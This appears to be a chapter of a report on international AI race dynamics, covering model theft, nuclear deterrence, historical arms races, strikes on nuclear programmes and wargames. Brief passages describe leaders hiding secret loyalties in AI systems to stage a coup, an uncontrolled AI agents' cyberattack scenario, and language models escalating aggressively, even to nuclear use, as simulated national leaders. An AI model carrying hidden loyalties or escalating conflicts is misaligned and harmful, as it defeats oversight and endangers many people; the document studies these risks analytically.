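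Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but so far most of that movement has favoured the United States. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did six years later. But *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports, citing Stanford, that the flow of technical experts into the United States is slowing to a trickle. The United States could keep nearly all its current experts and still lose this advantage over time as fewer new ones arrive.

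Theft is the most direct way for a trailing state to catch up. A spy who steals a finished model closes the gap in a day, and IAPS doubts that American projects can keep Chinese spies out. But the thief still needs chips to run the model and must keep improving it. If capability doubled every month, the leader's newest model would be sixteen times as capable as the stolen one after four months, unless the thief improved it or stole a newer one.

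The other channels would also be less effective when research moved so fast. Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method might need about three months to train a model with it. At one doubling a month, the leader would by then have advanced eightfold. Copying would also become harder if the leader stopped selling access to its best systems, which a government might demand once it thought they were decisive. Diffusion can explain why the lag is small today, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a small gap after AI takes over most research.

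### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone if its economy grew until all others were small by comparison. Forethought, a research organisation, examined this possibility in 2025. Whether it could happen depends largely on whether AI makes growth fast but steady, or faster every year.

Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI raises its growth to 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent. After about five years, the country would be producing more than everyone else combined. But if the others adopted the same technology after two years and then grew just as fast, its share would settle at about 35 per cent.

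The same two-year lead gives a much larger advantage if growth accelerates. If the leader's growth rate doubles every year, from 30 per cent to 60, 120 and 240, and the rest of the world follows the same path two years later, the leader passes half of world output in the third year and reaches about 70 per cent in the fourth.

These rates are invented, and the later ones are far higher than any economy has achieved. Factories, power plants and mines take time to build, and a country growing that fast would probably need minerals and equipment that other states could refuse to sell. It would also need those limits to slow its rivals at least as much. A follower with more factories might grow faster than a country that led in AI but built slowly.

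### Whether AI could defeat nuclear forces

Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a country with most of the world's output would not automatically control other countries. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A state whose nuclear forces survive an attack can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing the war, whereas before nuclear weapons it had to defeat the enemy's army first.

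To overcome this, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads, and hitting them all at almost the same moment. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 such targets, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent, at least one target would survive almost one time in ten, and a single submarine can carry many warheads.

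AI could improve these odds by combining data from huge numbers of sensors. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who thinks the calculation may be impossible for any computer once the defender adds enough decoys. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack either, so although an AI system might estimate a high chance of success, its owner could not check the estimate without starting a nuclear war.

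The defender could also change how it hides its weapons. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine-hunters could not reach them. A cyberattack might disable the systems that carry launch orders, but the defender could isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks and back them up with printed codes. Fearon expects the damage from such an attack to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

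A missile defence that stops every missile looks even harder to achieve. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Even if the defence worked, an enemy could send a bomb by sea or smuggle one in beforehand. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Believers in AI dominance think this underestimates how much AI could change at once. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's forecast that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. With that many, a defender might not need to tell decoys from warheads, because it could shoot at everything. Better sensors might also find many submarines by the same method, so the chances of finding each one would no longer be independent. Aschenbrenner concludes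 that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

The strongest argument against Fearon is about timing. His countermeasures would work only if the defender saw the danger and had time to respond. Moving submarines or hiding warheads could take years, while a rival during an intelligence explosion might need only months to find a weakness. But the attacker would also need hardware, such as sensors, interceptors and factories. A cyberattack would not need that hardware, so a surprise cyberattack on launch systems seems a more plausible early danger than a perfect missile shield.

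Fearon is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear command systems. His argument is persuasive against the specific methods people have proposed, especially for a state with many well-hidden weapons, but it cannot exclude methods nobody has thought of. He doubts that planning against unlimited powers is useful.

A government that feared a disarming attack might hide bombs in foreign ports or program missiles so that nobody could redirect them after launch. Such countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence despite AI, but make it more dangerous.

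### From design to deployment

Even if AI couldn't defeat a rival's nuclear forces, it could help a state win conventional battles and pressure other states. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Caring more about what is at stake can then matter as much as having the stronger army. A state with superior AI might seize a disputed island that its rival cared little about, but trying to overthrow the rival's government would be much riskier.

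To use a new weapon, a state also has to build it, buy it and teach its forces to fight with it. Suppose a drone system takes two years to design, four to test and manufacture, and four to bring into service. If AI cut the design time to zero, the process would still take eight years. AI could shorten the other stages too, but Fearon points out that they involve thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. An air force that wants to keep its pilots, for example, may resist even a good plan to replace them with drones.

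The state that reorganises its arms industry best could therefore gain more than the state that first has the best model. This matters because the United States leads in models and China in manufacturing. Those who expect an AI lead to become dominance reply that AI would eventually run the factories too. They may be right, but the first automated factories would have to be built using existing ones, which would give rivals time to respond.

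AI hacking tools can go from the laboratory into use much faster than ships or missiles. If one side alone could find every hidden intruder in its own networks and disable the enemy's communications, its conventional forces might gain a large temporary advantage. If both sides had similar tools, neither could be sure its own systems would work, and Fearon thinks this uncertainty might make both more reluctant to start a war.

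### Whether dominance would last

If one country became dominant, other nuclear powers might keep their territory but depend on that country's AI. Other states would then have strong reasons to build alternatives, pool resources and withhold supplies the leader needed.

Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in 2026 that something like this may already be starting. Governments worry about depending on foreign AI and are willing to pay more for their own systems, even if they are less mature. High defence spending gives AI companies in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine a market to grow in, much as Cold War contracts helped create Silicon Valley. Closer ties between American technology companies and the US military add to foreign distrust.

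A collapse in AI investment could also shift the contest. Large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and some investors doubt that the returns will justify it. If the boom collapsed, companies and governments might turn to cheaper open models that are good enough for most purposes. Chatham House thinks China and smaller countries are better placed to compete in spreading and applying AI than in building the most advanced systems.

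Chatham House acknowledges that the United States and China still lead clearly in research, investment and computing power, and it calls its own projections speculative. Its evidence is mainly about the AI industry, which could have many successful suppliers even if only one or two countries could build the most powerful systems. Having many suppliers would matter most if countries could defend themselves with AI that was not the most advanced, but it would offer little protection if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. In an intelligence explosion, the new suppliers might also have no time to catch up.

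Dominance could also break down from within. The winner's leaders might disagree about who controlled the AI, and the officials, soldiers and companies that built it would have different claims to it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that a state that won the race might not remain internally stable.

Fearon cites a 2025 paper for Forethought in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects could seize power. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or inform on the others. A leader with a personally loyal AI workforce, perhaps with control of robots and drones, would need far fewer people. The leader could also hide that loyalty in the AI systems before anyone else relied on them.

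A successful coup would leave the state's AI lead intact but give fewer people control of it, so other countries might face the same dominant power under a more dangerous ruler. A failed coup could split the army, damage data centres and give rivals time to catch up. AI surveillance might later help a ruler detect opposition, so the winning state could be least stable while its leaders were still deciding who would command the new systems.

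## The historical record of arms races, rising powers and preventive attacks

Many governments have seen a rival start to overtake them in warships, armies or nuclear reactors, and historians and statisticians have counted how often they went to war. We can't predict from today's AI rankings how a government will behave when the same happens in AI.

### Arms races and war

Most statistical studies test whether a dispute between two states is more likely to become a war when both have been arming quickly. Michael Wallace reported the most dramatic result in 1979, from 99 serious disputes between major powers. According to Miller's (2025) review of the debate, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

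Wallace scored each pair of rivals by multiplying the growth rates of their military spending. Growth rates of 4 and 5 per cent would give a score of 20, but so would rates of 20 and 1 per cent, so a one-sided build-up could count as a race. He also split the world wars into many separate pairs of states, so most of the wars in his data came from a few very large conflicts. Miller adds that Wallace never made his measure public and that critics could not reproduce it.

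In 1983 Paul Diehl used a different arms race index and a different list of disputes, and most of the link between arms races and war disappeared. Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in 1997 with *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, which tested more than one measure of arming on more than one list of disputes. The link to war was positive and significant in every test, and removing the contested cases from the world wars made little difference. Miller later tested newer data on confrontations between established rivals, counting a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died. He warns that his measure of a build-up is still unfinished.

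| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Excluding Wallace's findings, about a quarter of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, roughly two to three times the rate for other disputes. War is therefore more likely in disputes that follow an arms race, but an arms race is a poor predictor of war. More than half of the wars in Sample's data had no arms race before them.

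Hostility, rather than the weapons themselves, may raise the risk of war, since states arm against the same enemies they are most likely to fight. Suppose that 100 pairs of states are bitterly hostile and 400 are mildly hostile, and that 30 per cent of the bitter pairs and 5 per cent of the mild ones go to war whether or not they arm. If 60 of the bitter pairs and 40 of the mild ones arm, 20 per cent of the arming pairs will fight, compared with 7.5 per cent of the rest. Those rates are very close to Miller's, even though arming has no effect in this example.

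Studies of disputes also miss any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

Part of this challenge is that states may arm only because they already expect to fight, which would make an arms race a symptom of the coming war rather than a cause. Sample later examined this in *Anticipating War?* (2016). She found that states with territorial disputes did anticipate war, but made their final preparations only after their relations had deteriorated over time. She takes this as support for the "steps to war" theory, which holds that territorial disputes seldom lead to war unless policies such as arms build-ups make them worse. If she is right, an AI race is more dangerous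 when the rivals also have a territorial dispute, such as the one over Taiwan.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, compared military spending with armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years and found little sign that arming causes war. Countries often spend more because they expect a fight, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Even so, conflict did not become more likely in the short run after spending rose. A 12 per cent rise in spending, about the average yearly change, was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied, so this is a fall of about half a percentage point.

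But most of those conflicts were civil wars. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked at direct fighting between pairs of states, they found no significant effect. They also found that higher spending went with slightly more conflict in autocracies and less in democracies, and with more battle deaths per year once a war had started. Arms races probably make existing quarrels somewhat more dangerous, but nobody has isolated by how much.

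### Rising and ruling powers

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that war becomes more likely when a rising state threatens to displace a ruling one. He calls this Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. Hanania (2021) notes that a naive reader would take this to mean the United States and China have about a 75 per cent chance of war in the coming decades. Allison himself does not think war is inevitable, as a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, acknowledges.

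Sixteen cases would be a small sample even if Allison had drawn them at random. Twelve wars in 16 cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 50 and 90 per cent. Allison also had to judge which states were rising and which were ruling, and rivalries that ended in war are easier to remember than peaceful ones, such as China's economy overtaking Japan's in 2010. Five more peaceful cases would have lowered the share ending in war to 57 per cent.

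Graduate students and faculty at New York University tried to replicate the count. Their study, published by the university's graduate school, identified 21 cases instead of 16. The team then excluded three it attributed to religious or dynastic conflict, because such quarrels have no parallel in relations between the United States and China. That left 18. The exclusion is reasonable, but the changing total shows how much the result depends on who draws up the list. Allison's project has invited suggestions for further cases, and its *Resources and Methodology* page describes continuing work on how to measure national power and how leaders perceive changes in it.

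The timing of the wars may matter more than their number. All 12 came from the 14 rivalries that began before nuclear weapons appeared at the end of the Second World War. The two later rivalries, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between reunited Germany and its neighbours Britain and France, did not lead to war. The 75 per cent figure combines both periods, and two cases are too few to show how much the odds of war have fallen.

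Even an accurate count of wars would not show which state dominated afterwards. Britain helped defeat Germany in both world wars but emerged from the second much weaker than the United States. A war between the two leading states in an AI race could likewise leave a third country stronger than either.

### The number of great powers

Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and later work that two great powers are safer than several. Each knows its main rival and watches it closely. Each also relies mainly on its own resources, so an ally's defection matters less. With more great powers, a state may misjudge who will fight on which side, as several governments did in 1914.

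Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer drew the opposite conclusion in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, also from 1964. They expected arms races to slow when there were more powers, because each would have to divide its attention among more rivals. With five powers instead of two, for example, a state that divided its attention equally would give each rival a quarter of it rather than all of it. States that opposed each other on one issue might also need each other on another.

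Five powers form ten pairs, and a war could start in any of them, so the risk for each pair would have to fall by about 90 per cent to keep the total risk the same as with two powers. In an AI race, a third bloc might calm relations between the first two, but it would also add two new relationships that could go wrong.

A state that is the only great power can still go to war often. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro (not the Monteiro of the spending study) reports that the United States was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years made up less than 10 per cent of the country's history but more than 25 per cent of its time at war. Monteiro argues that smaller states at odds with the dominant power have no other great power to protect them, so some arm themselves and resist. The dominant power also has no rival to restrain it from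 attacking them. An AI race that left one state dominant could therefore end the danger of war between great powers but leave many smaller wars.

These theories rest on very few cases. Since 1815 the world has had one long multipolar period, one bipolar period and one generally accepted unipolar period. The bipolar period coincided with the arrival of nuclear weapons, so nobody can say how much of its peace came from having two powers and how much from fear of those weapons. Some statistical studies count every year separately, which gives them more observations but no new cases.

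### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedent for an attack on a rival's AI project is an attack on a nuclear programme, because in both cases the attacker wants to destroy a few valuable sites before they produce a weapon. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. All three conditions would arguably hold if the United States considered attacking China's AI projects.

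But governments have considered such attacks more readily than they have carried them out. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered doing so in 1969, but neither government went ahead. Most actual attacks either took place during a war, as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway did, or hit much weaker states. No state has attacked the nuclear programme of a great power with which it was not already at war. This record is the most relevant comparison for an AI race, though it involves only a handful of decisions, and which plans we know about depends on which archives have opened.

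#### The American monopoly

The United States had the best opportunity for a preventive war between 1945 and August 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country it didn't trust to build atomic bombs. Other Americans raised the idea of preventive war, but President Truman's government never adopted it.

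The American nuclear monopoly was of limited use. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet army might have responded by overrunning western Europe. Many officials also thought an unprovoked attack would be immoral, and they believed they had time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. In September 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier.

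The United States had a nuclear monopoly, expected to lose it, and did not attack. This counts against the RAND argument that a state is most likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly. But US restraint is less reassuring if AI would offer a quick victory with acceptable losses, which fifty atomic bombs did not. The CIA's mistake is also a historical example of the timing problem with MAIM.

#### Osirak

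On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it went to war with an American-led coalition ten years later.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and concludes that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and the 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped it.

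The disagreement is about what would have happened without the raid. If Iraq would otherwise have used the reactor to make plutonium for weapons, the raid gained Israel several years. If French technicians and international inspectors would have prevented that, the raid may have made matters worse.

An attack can badly damage a weapons programme and still bring the weapon closer, if the government responds by working harder. Suppose a programme needs 20 units of work and completes two a year, so it will take ten years. An attack raises the remaining work to 30 units, but the government doubles its effort to four units a year and finishes in seven and a half years. Whether an attack on an AI project would have the same effect depends partly on whether the state attacked was already working as hard as it could.

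#### Iran

Iran's programme has faced sabotage as well as bombing. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. The attack seems to have delayed the programme without persuading the government to give it up. It is the best-known precedent for the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on.

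In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. President Trump declared the sites obliterated. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks Iran restricted access for international inspectors, who could no longer verify where this uranium was.

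The bombing therefore damaged the programme and made what remained of it harder to monitor. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, with aims that went beyond its nuclear sites. The longer-term effect on Iran's ability and desire to build a bomb is uncertain, but a second attack within a year fits the idea that such attacks delay a nuclear programme only temporarily. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

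### The Cold War and its smaller wars

The Cold War, which lasted about four decades, is the main historical example of sustained polarisation. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in other countries' wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that there were dozens of these proxy wars and that none became a direct war between the superpowers.

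That record depends on which rivals we count. Kempkey and colleagues treat Korea as the closest call because Washington and Moscow did not openly go to war, although Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. Korea is a worse precedent for a race between the United States and China, whose troops fought each other there from 1950 to 1953 in a war that began between two Korean governments.

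The fact that no proxy war became a superpower war is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 2 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still have been a 45 per cent chance that none did.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers managed a high risk, sometimes only narrowly. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each one and correctly dismissed them all, so not every false alarm was a near-war, but the system had to keep working for decades. During a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base, a single crew had the physical ability, though not the authority, to launch nuclear missiles. In 1973, a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours led to a nuclear alert, even though relations between the superpowers were supposedly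 improving.

#### How a small war could become a large one

Kempkey and colleagues show how smaller wars could draw in great powers by multiplying four quantities: how often such wars occur, how often great powers back opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often crisis management fails. They do not put numbers on the whole chain, but an invented example shows why the last quantity matters. Suppose 30 smaller wars begin in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in ten of them, and five of those become dangerous. If crisis management works 99 per cent of the time, the expected number of great-power wars in the decade is 0.05. If it works 90 per cent of the time, the expected number is 0.5, ten times as many.

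During the Cold War, managing crises depended on leaders who could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Patrons and their proxies were also separate enough that a proxy's action did not automatically commit its patron. Kempkey and colleagues worry that AI could weaken each of these protections. For example, an autonomous weapon in a proxy war might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and faked videos could make it harder for leaders to establish what had happened.

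They see the South China Sea as the most acute danger at present, because an incident between Chinese and Philippine ships could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines. Smaller wars could also raise the risk indirectly by speeding up the arms race. Ukraine's Avengers system uses AI to examine drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and other militaries are learning from what works in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl finding that arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals.

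The effect may well be smaller. States often use proxies because they want to avoid fighting each other directly. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more serious when it invaded openly in 2022. Drones in Ukraine also seem to have helped defenders more than attackers so far, which would reduce the temptation to strike first. AI might also improve early warning and communication.

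Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy wars will raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, but think the increase may be small. Still, proxy wars are a reason to doubt that a divided world would be safe just because the main rivals wanted to avoid war. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, so a crisis between the rivals could start in many places.

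### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments built the first atomic bombs and decided who could have them, but private companies build most advanced AI and sell it around the world. A truce between two governments would therefore also have to restrain companies that make money from the work the truce is meant to limit. An attack on a data centre might shut down hospitals and banks as well as a weapons project, so the country attacked could reasonably see it as an attack on its whole economy.

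AI models are also software, so people can copy them. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and four years of work before it could test a bomb, whereas a stolen AI model needs only chips to run. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even security as tight as the Manhattan Project's would leave rivals close behind. Copying makes a long monopoly less likely than the nuclear precedent suggests. It also makes a preventive attack less effective, because an attack like the bombing of the Osirak reactor would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

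Controlling chips might make up for some of this, much as controls on uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and once a company has released a trained model, nobody can recall every copy.

A nuclear test is a clear sign that a country has the bomb. American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the Soviet test of 1949 within days, and within weeks both governments knew that the American monopoly was over. A company could train a much more dangerous AI system without giving any sign that a foreign government could recognise.

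The bombing of Hiroshima also gave governments a shared understanding of what they were trying to prevent. For a few years they seriously discussed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed nuclear technology to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz contrasts this with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In one account she reviews, that treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If AI followed the same pattern, a serious agreement would be more likely between two evenly matched blocs than between a leader and a follower. But governments do not yet agree on how dangerous AI is, and they might have to reach an agreement before a disaster instead of after one.

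Finally, there is no agreed measure of a state's strength in AI. Even for ordinary weapons, researchers must decide what counts as a race. Nioutsikos, drawing on work about Greece and Turkey, looks for periods when both sides' military spending grew faster than its average during their rivalry. Paul Scharre, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, applies a similar test to AI and finds that military spending on it is growing far too slowly to qualify as an arms race. But most funding for advanced AI is commercial and would not appear in a military budget. Someone repeating Wallace's study for AI would have to choose between military budgets, company investment, numbers of chips and test scores, and the choice could change which states appeared to be racing and which appeared to be ahead.

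## Wargames with people and with language models

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival close to superintelligence, but researchers can study the choice with wargames. Players act as leaders in an invented crisis, make decisions and deal with the consequences. Researchers have also begun to use language models as players, which matters if real leaders come to rely on such models for advice.

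### What a wargame can show

Armed forces use wargames to train people and to study situations with few or no real cases, such as a war between nuclear powers. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that how and why players reach a decision is as valuable as the decision itself. A game might show which intelligence reports players ignore, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. Organisers therefore question the players afterwards.

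A wargame cannot show how often something would happen in reality. If 10 of 40 games ended in war, that would not mean the real chance of war was 25 per cent, because the same designers wrote the rules and chose the starting point for all 40. Playing more games would not solve this, because they would repeat the same assumptions.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race to AGI between the United States and China. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Because the players chose the export ban, the game is some evidence that people in that position find a ban attractive. But the moderator supplied the link to an invasion, so the game is no evidence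 that a ban would lead to one.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three of the game's designers learned from running 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

A game usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team has a budget and three kinds of strength: soft power, hard power and cyber power.

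A turn represents two years. In each turn a team chooses two policies, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a naval blockade, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The limit of two policies forces governments to neglect some problems. Teams commit to their choices without seeing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

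Research eventually leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Teams can invest in safety research first, but that takes effort away from the race. Each team has its own victory conditions, and it is possible for all of them to lose.

### Conflict in the games

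In what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "quite a few games", the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. In a typical case, China and Tencent would discover that Alphabet was close and launch a cyber operation to halt its research or steal the results. Without a treaty protecting their state's independence, players could see a rival's success as a threat to the state's existence.

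These were preventive attacks, and they count somewhat against Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker. But the attacks tended to come at the end of the game. Players who start a war on the last turn don't have to deal with its aftermath, so they have less reason to avoid it than real leaders do.

Taiwan mattered less in the games than in the Centre for Future Generations' "Arms race" scenario. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade the island and seize its chip factories. The invasions slowed American companies and made the world less stable, but they rarely decided the game. Players used nuclear weapons in only a few games.

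Cyber power mattered more. Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in hacking, and a successful theft on the last turn could erase a lead that a team had built over the whole game. Occasionally one side gained such a large advantage in hacking that the game ended before anyone built transformative AI.

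The facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed forces. They suggest this is because rivals can see an army grow, while teams often built up cyber power in secret. If the same is true in a real race, governments might be calmer about a contest in drones and ships than about one in hacking tools.

Often, more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn, so many games ended with several powers. These endings could still be unsafe because each team's system needed its own dice roll, and one unsafe system was enough to ruin the outcome for everyone.

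### Cooperation in the games

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Cheating was harder when teams had put more work into verification. Agreements drafted in a hurry near the end did worst, and sometimes collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting in the final minutes. The best results came when governments recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed a treaty with strong verification.

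No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI safety, and some worked on it, so one might have expected them to be unusually cautious. The rules may partly explain why no team waited, since a team that did so risked losing the game, but a real company or government in a race would face similar pressure.

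Players also formed national blocs without being told to. The Chinese government team and the Chinese company often sat at one table and planned every move together. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but they deceived it more often and expected favours in return, such as lighter regulation.

Other patterns reflect the players more than the countries. Players generally portrayed China as consistent and at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president as a threat to existing agreements. But almost half of the games took place in Britain and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

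Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that fear of AI could cause a direct war. They also came to believe that rivals need to agree that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their independence, whoever builds transformative AI first. With such a guarantee, they would accept China winning the race as far better than a global catastrophe.

The winner could break such a guarantee, which is the commitment problem Fearon described. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building technical limits into the AI systems and having each side inspect the other's work to check for them. They admit that this would take unprecedented cooperation on each country's most sensitive technology.

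### How far to trust these patterns

The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the terms "often" and "quite a few" rest partly on memory. Their impressions are also not independent, because they shared lessons with each other while the games were going on. In at least 10 games, most of the players worked in AI development or AI governance.

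Some results follow directly from the rules. Companies outran governments in most games, for instance, but the designers wrote the rules so that this would happen unless governments planned ahead. The refusal to delay and the alliances between companies and governments are better evidence, because players were free to choose otherwise.

### Other exercises with people

RAND's exercises are shorter and usually cover one crisis rather than a whole race. Girven, a RAND researcher, says his team ran 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is roughly 13 players a session.

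*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one of these scenarios, the players' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to a new "AGI". That judgement depended on what each player meant by AGI. Players who expected whoever got there first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

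These players wanted to bypass the normal procedures, but someone following those procedures might notice that the intelligence was wrong. Two officials who had seen the same evidence might recommend opposite policies only because they defined AGI differently.

Another RAND exercise put players on a committee advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that a key need was to establish who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. Under MAIM, a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival for damage that a rogue system caused.

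The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. In these games, a player can take the role of the AI systems, so their actions depend on one person's idea of how an advanced AI would behave. The games helped shape *AI 2027*, so any resemblance between them and the scenario is not independent support for it.

### Language models as national leaders

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and lasted 14 simulated days. Each day the models picked from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. All the models escalated early on, none became more peaceful over the course of a game, and all tended to start arms races. Some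 games involved sudden nuclear escalation, with no pattern that would have let an observer predict it.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Small differences in how the researchers described the scenario also greatly affected the models' choices. AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies several times.

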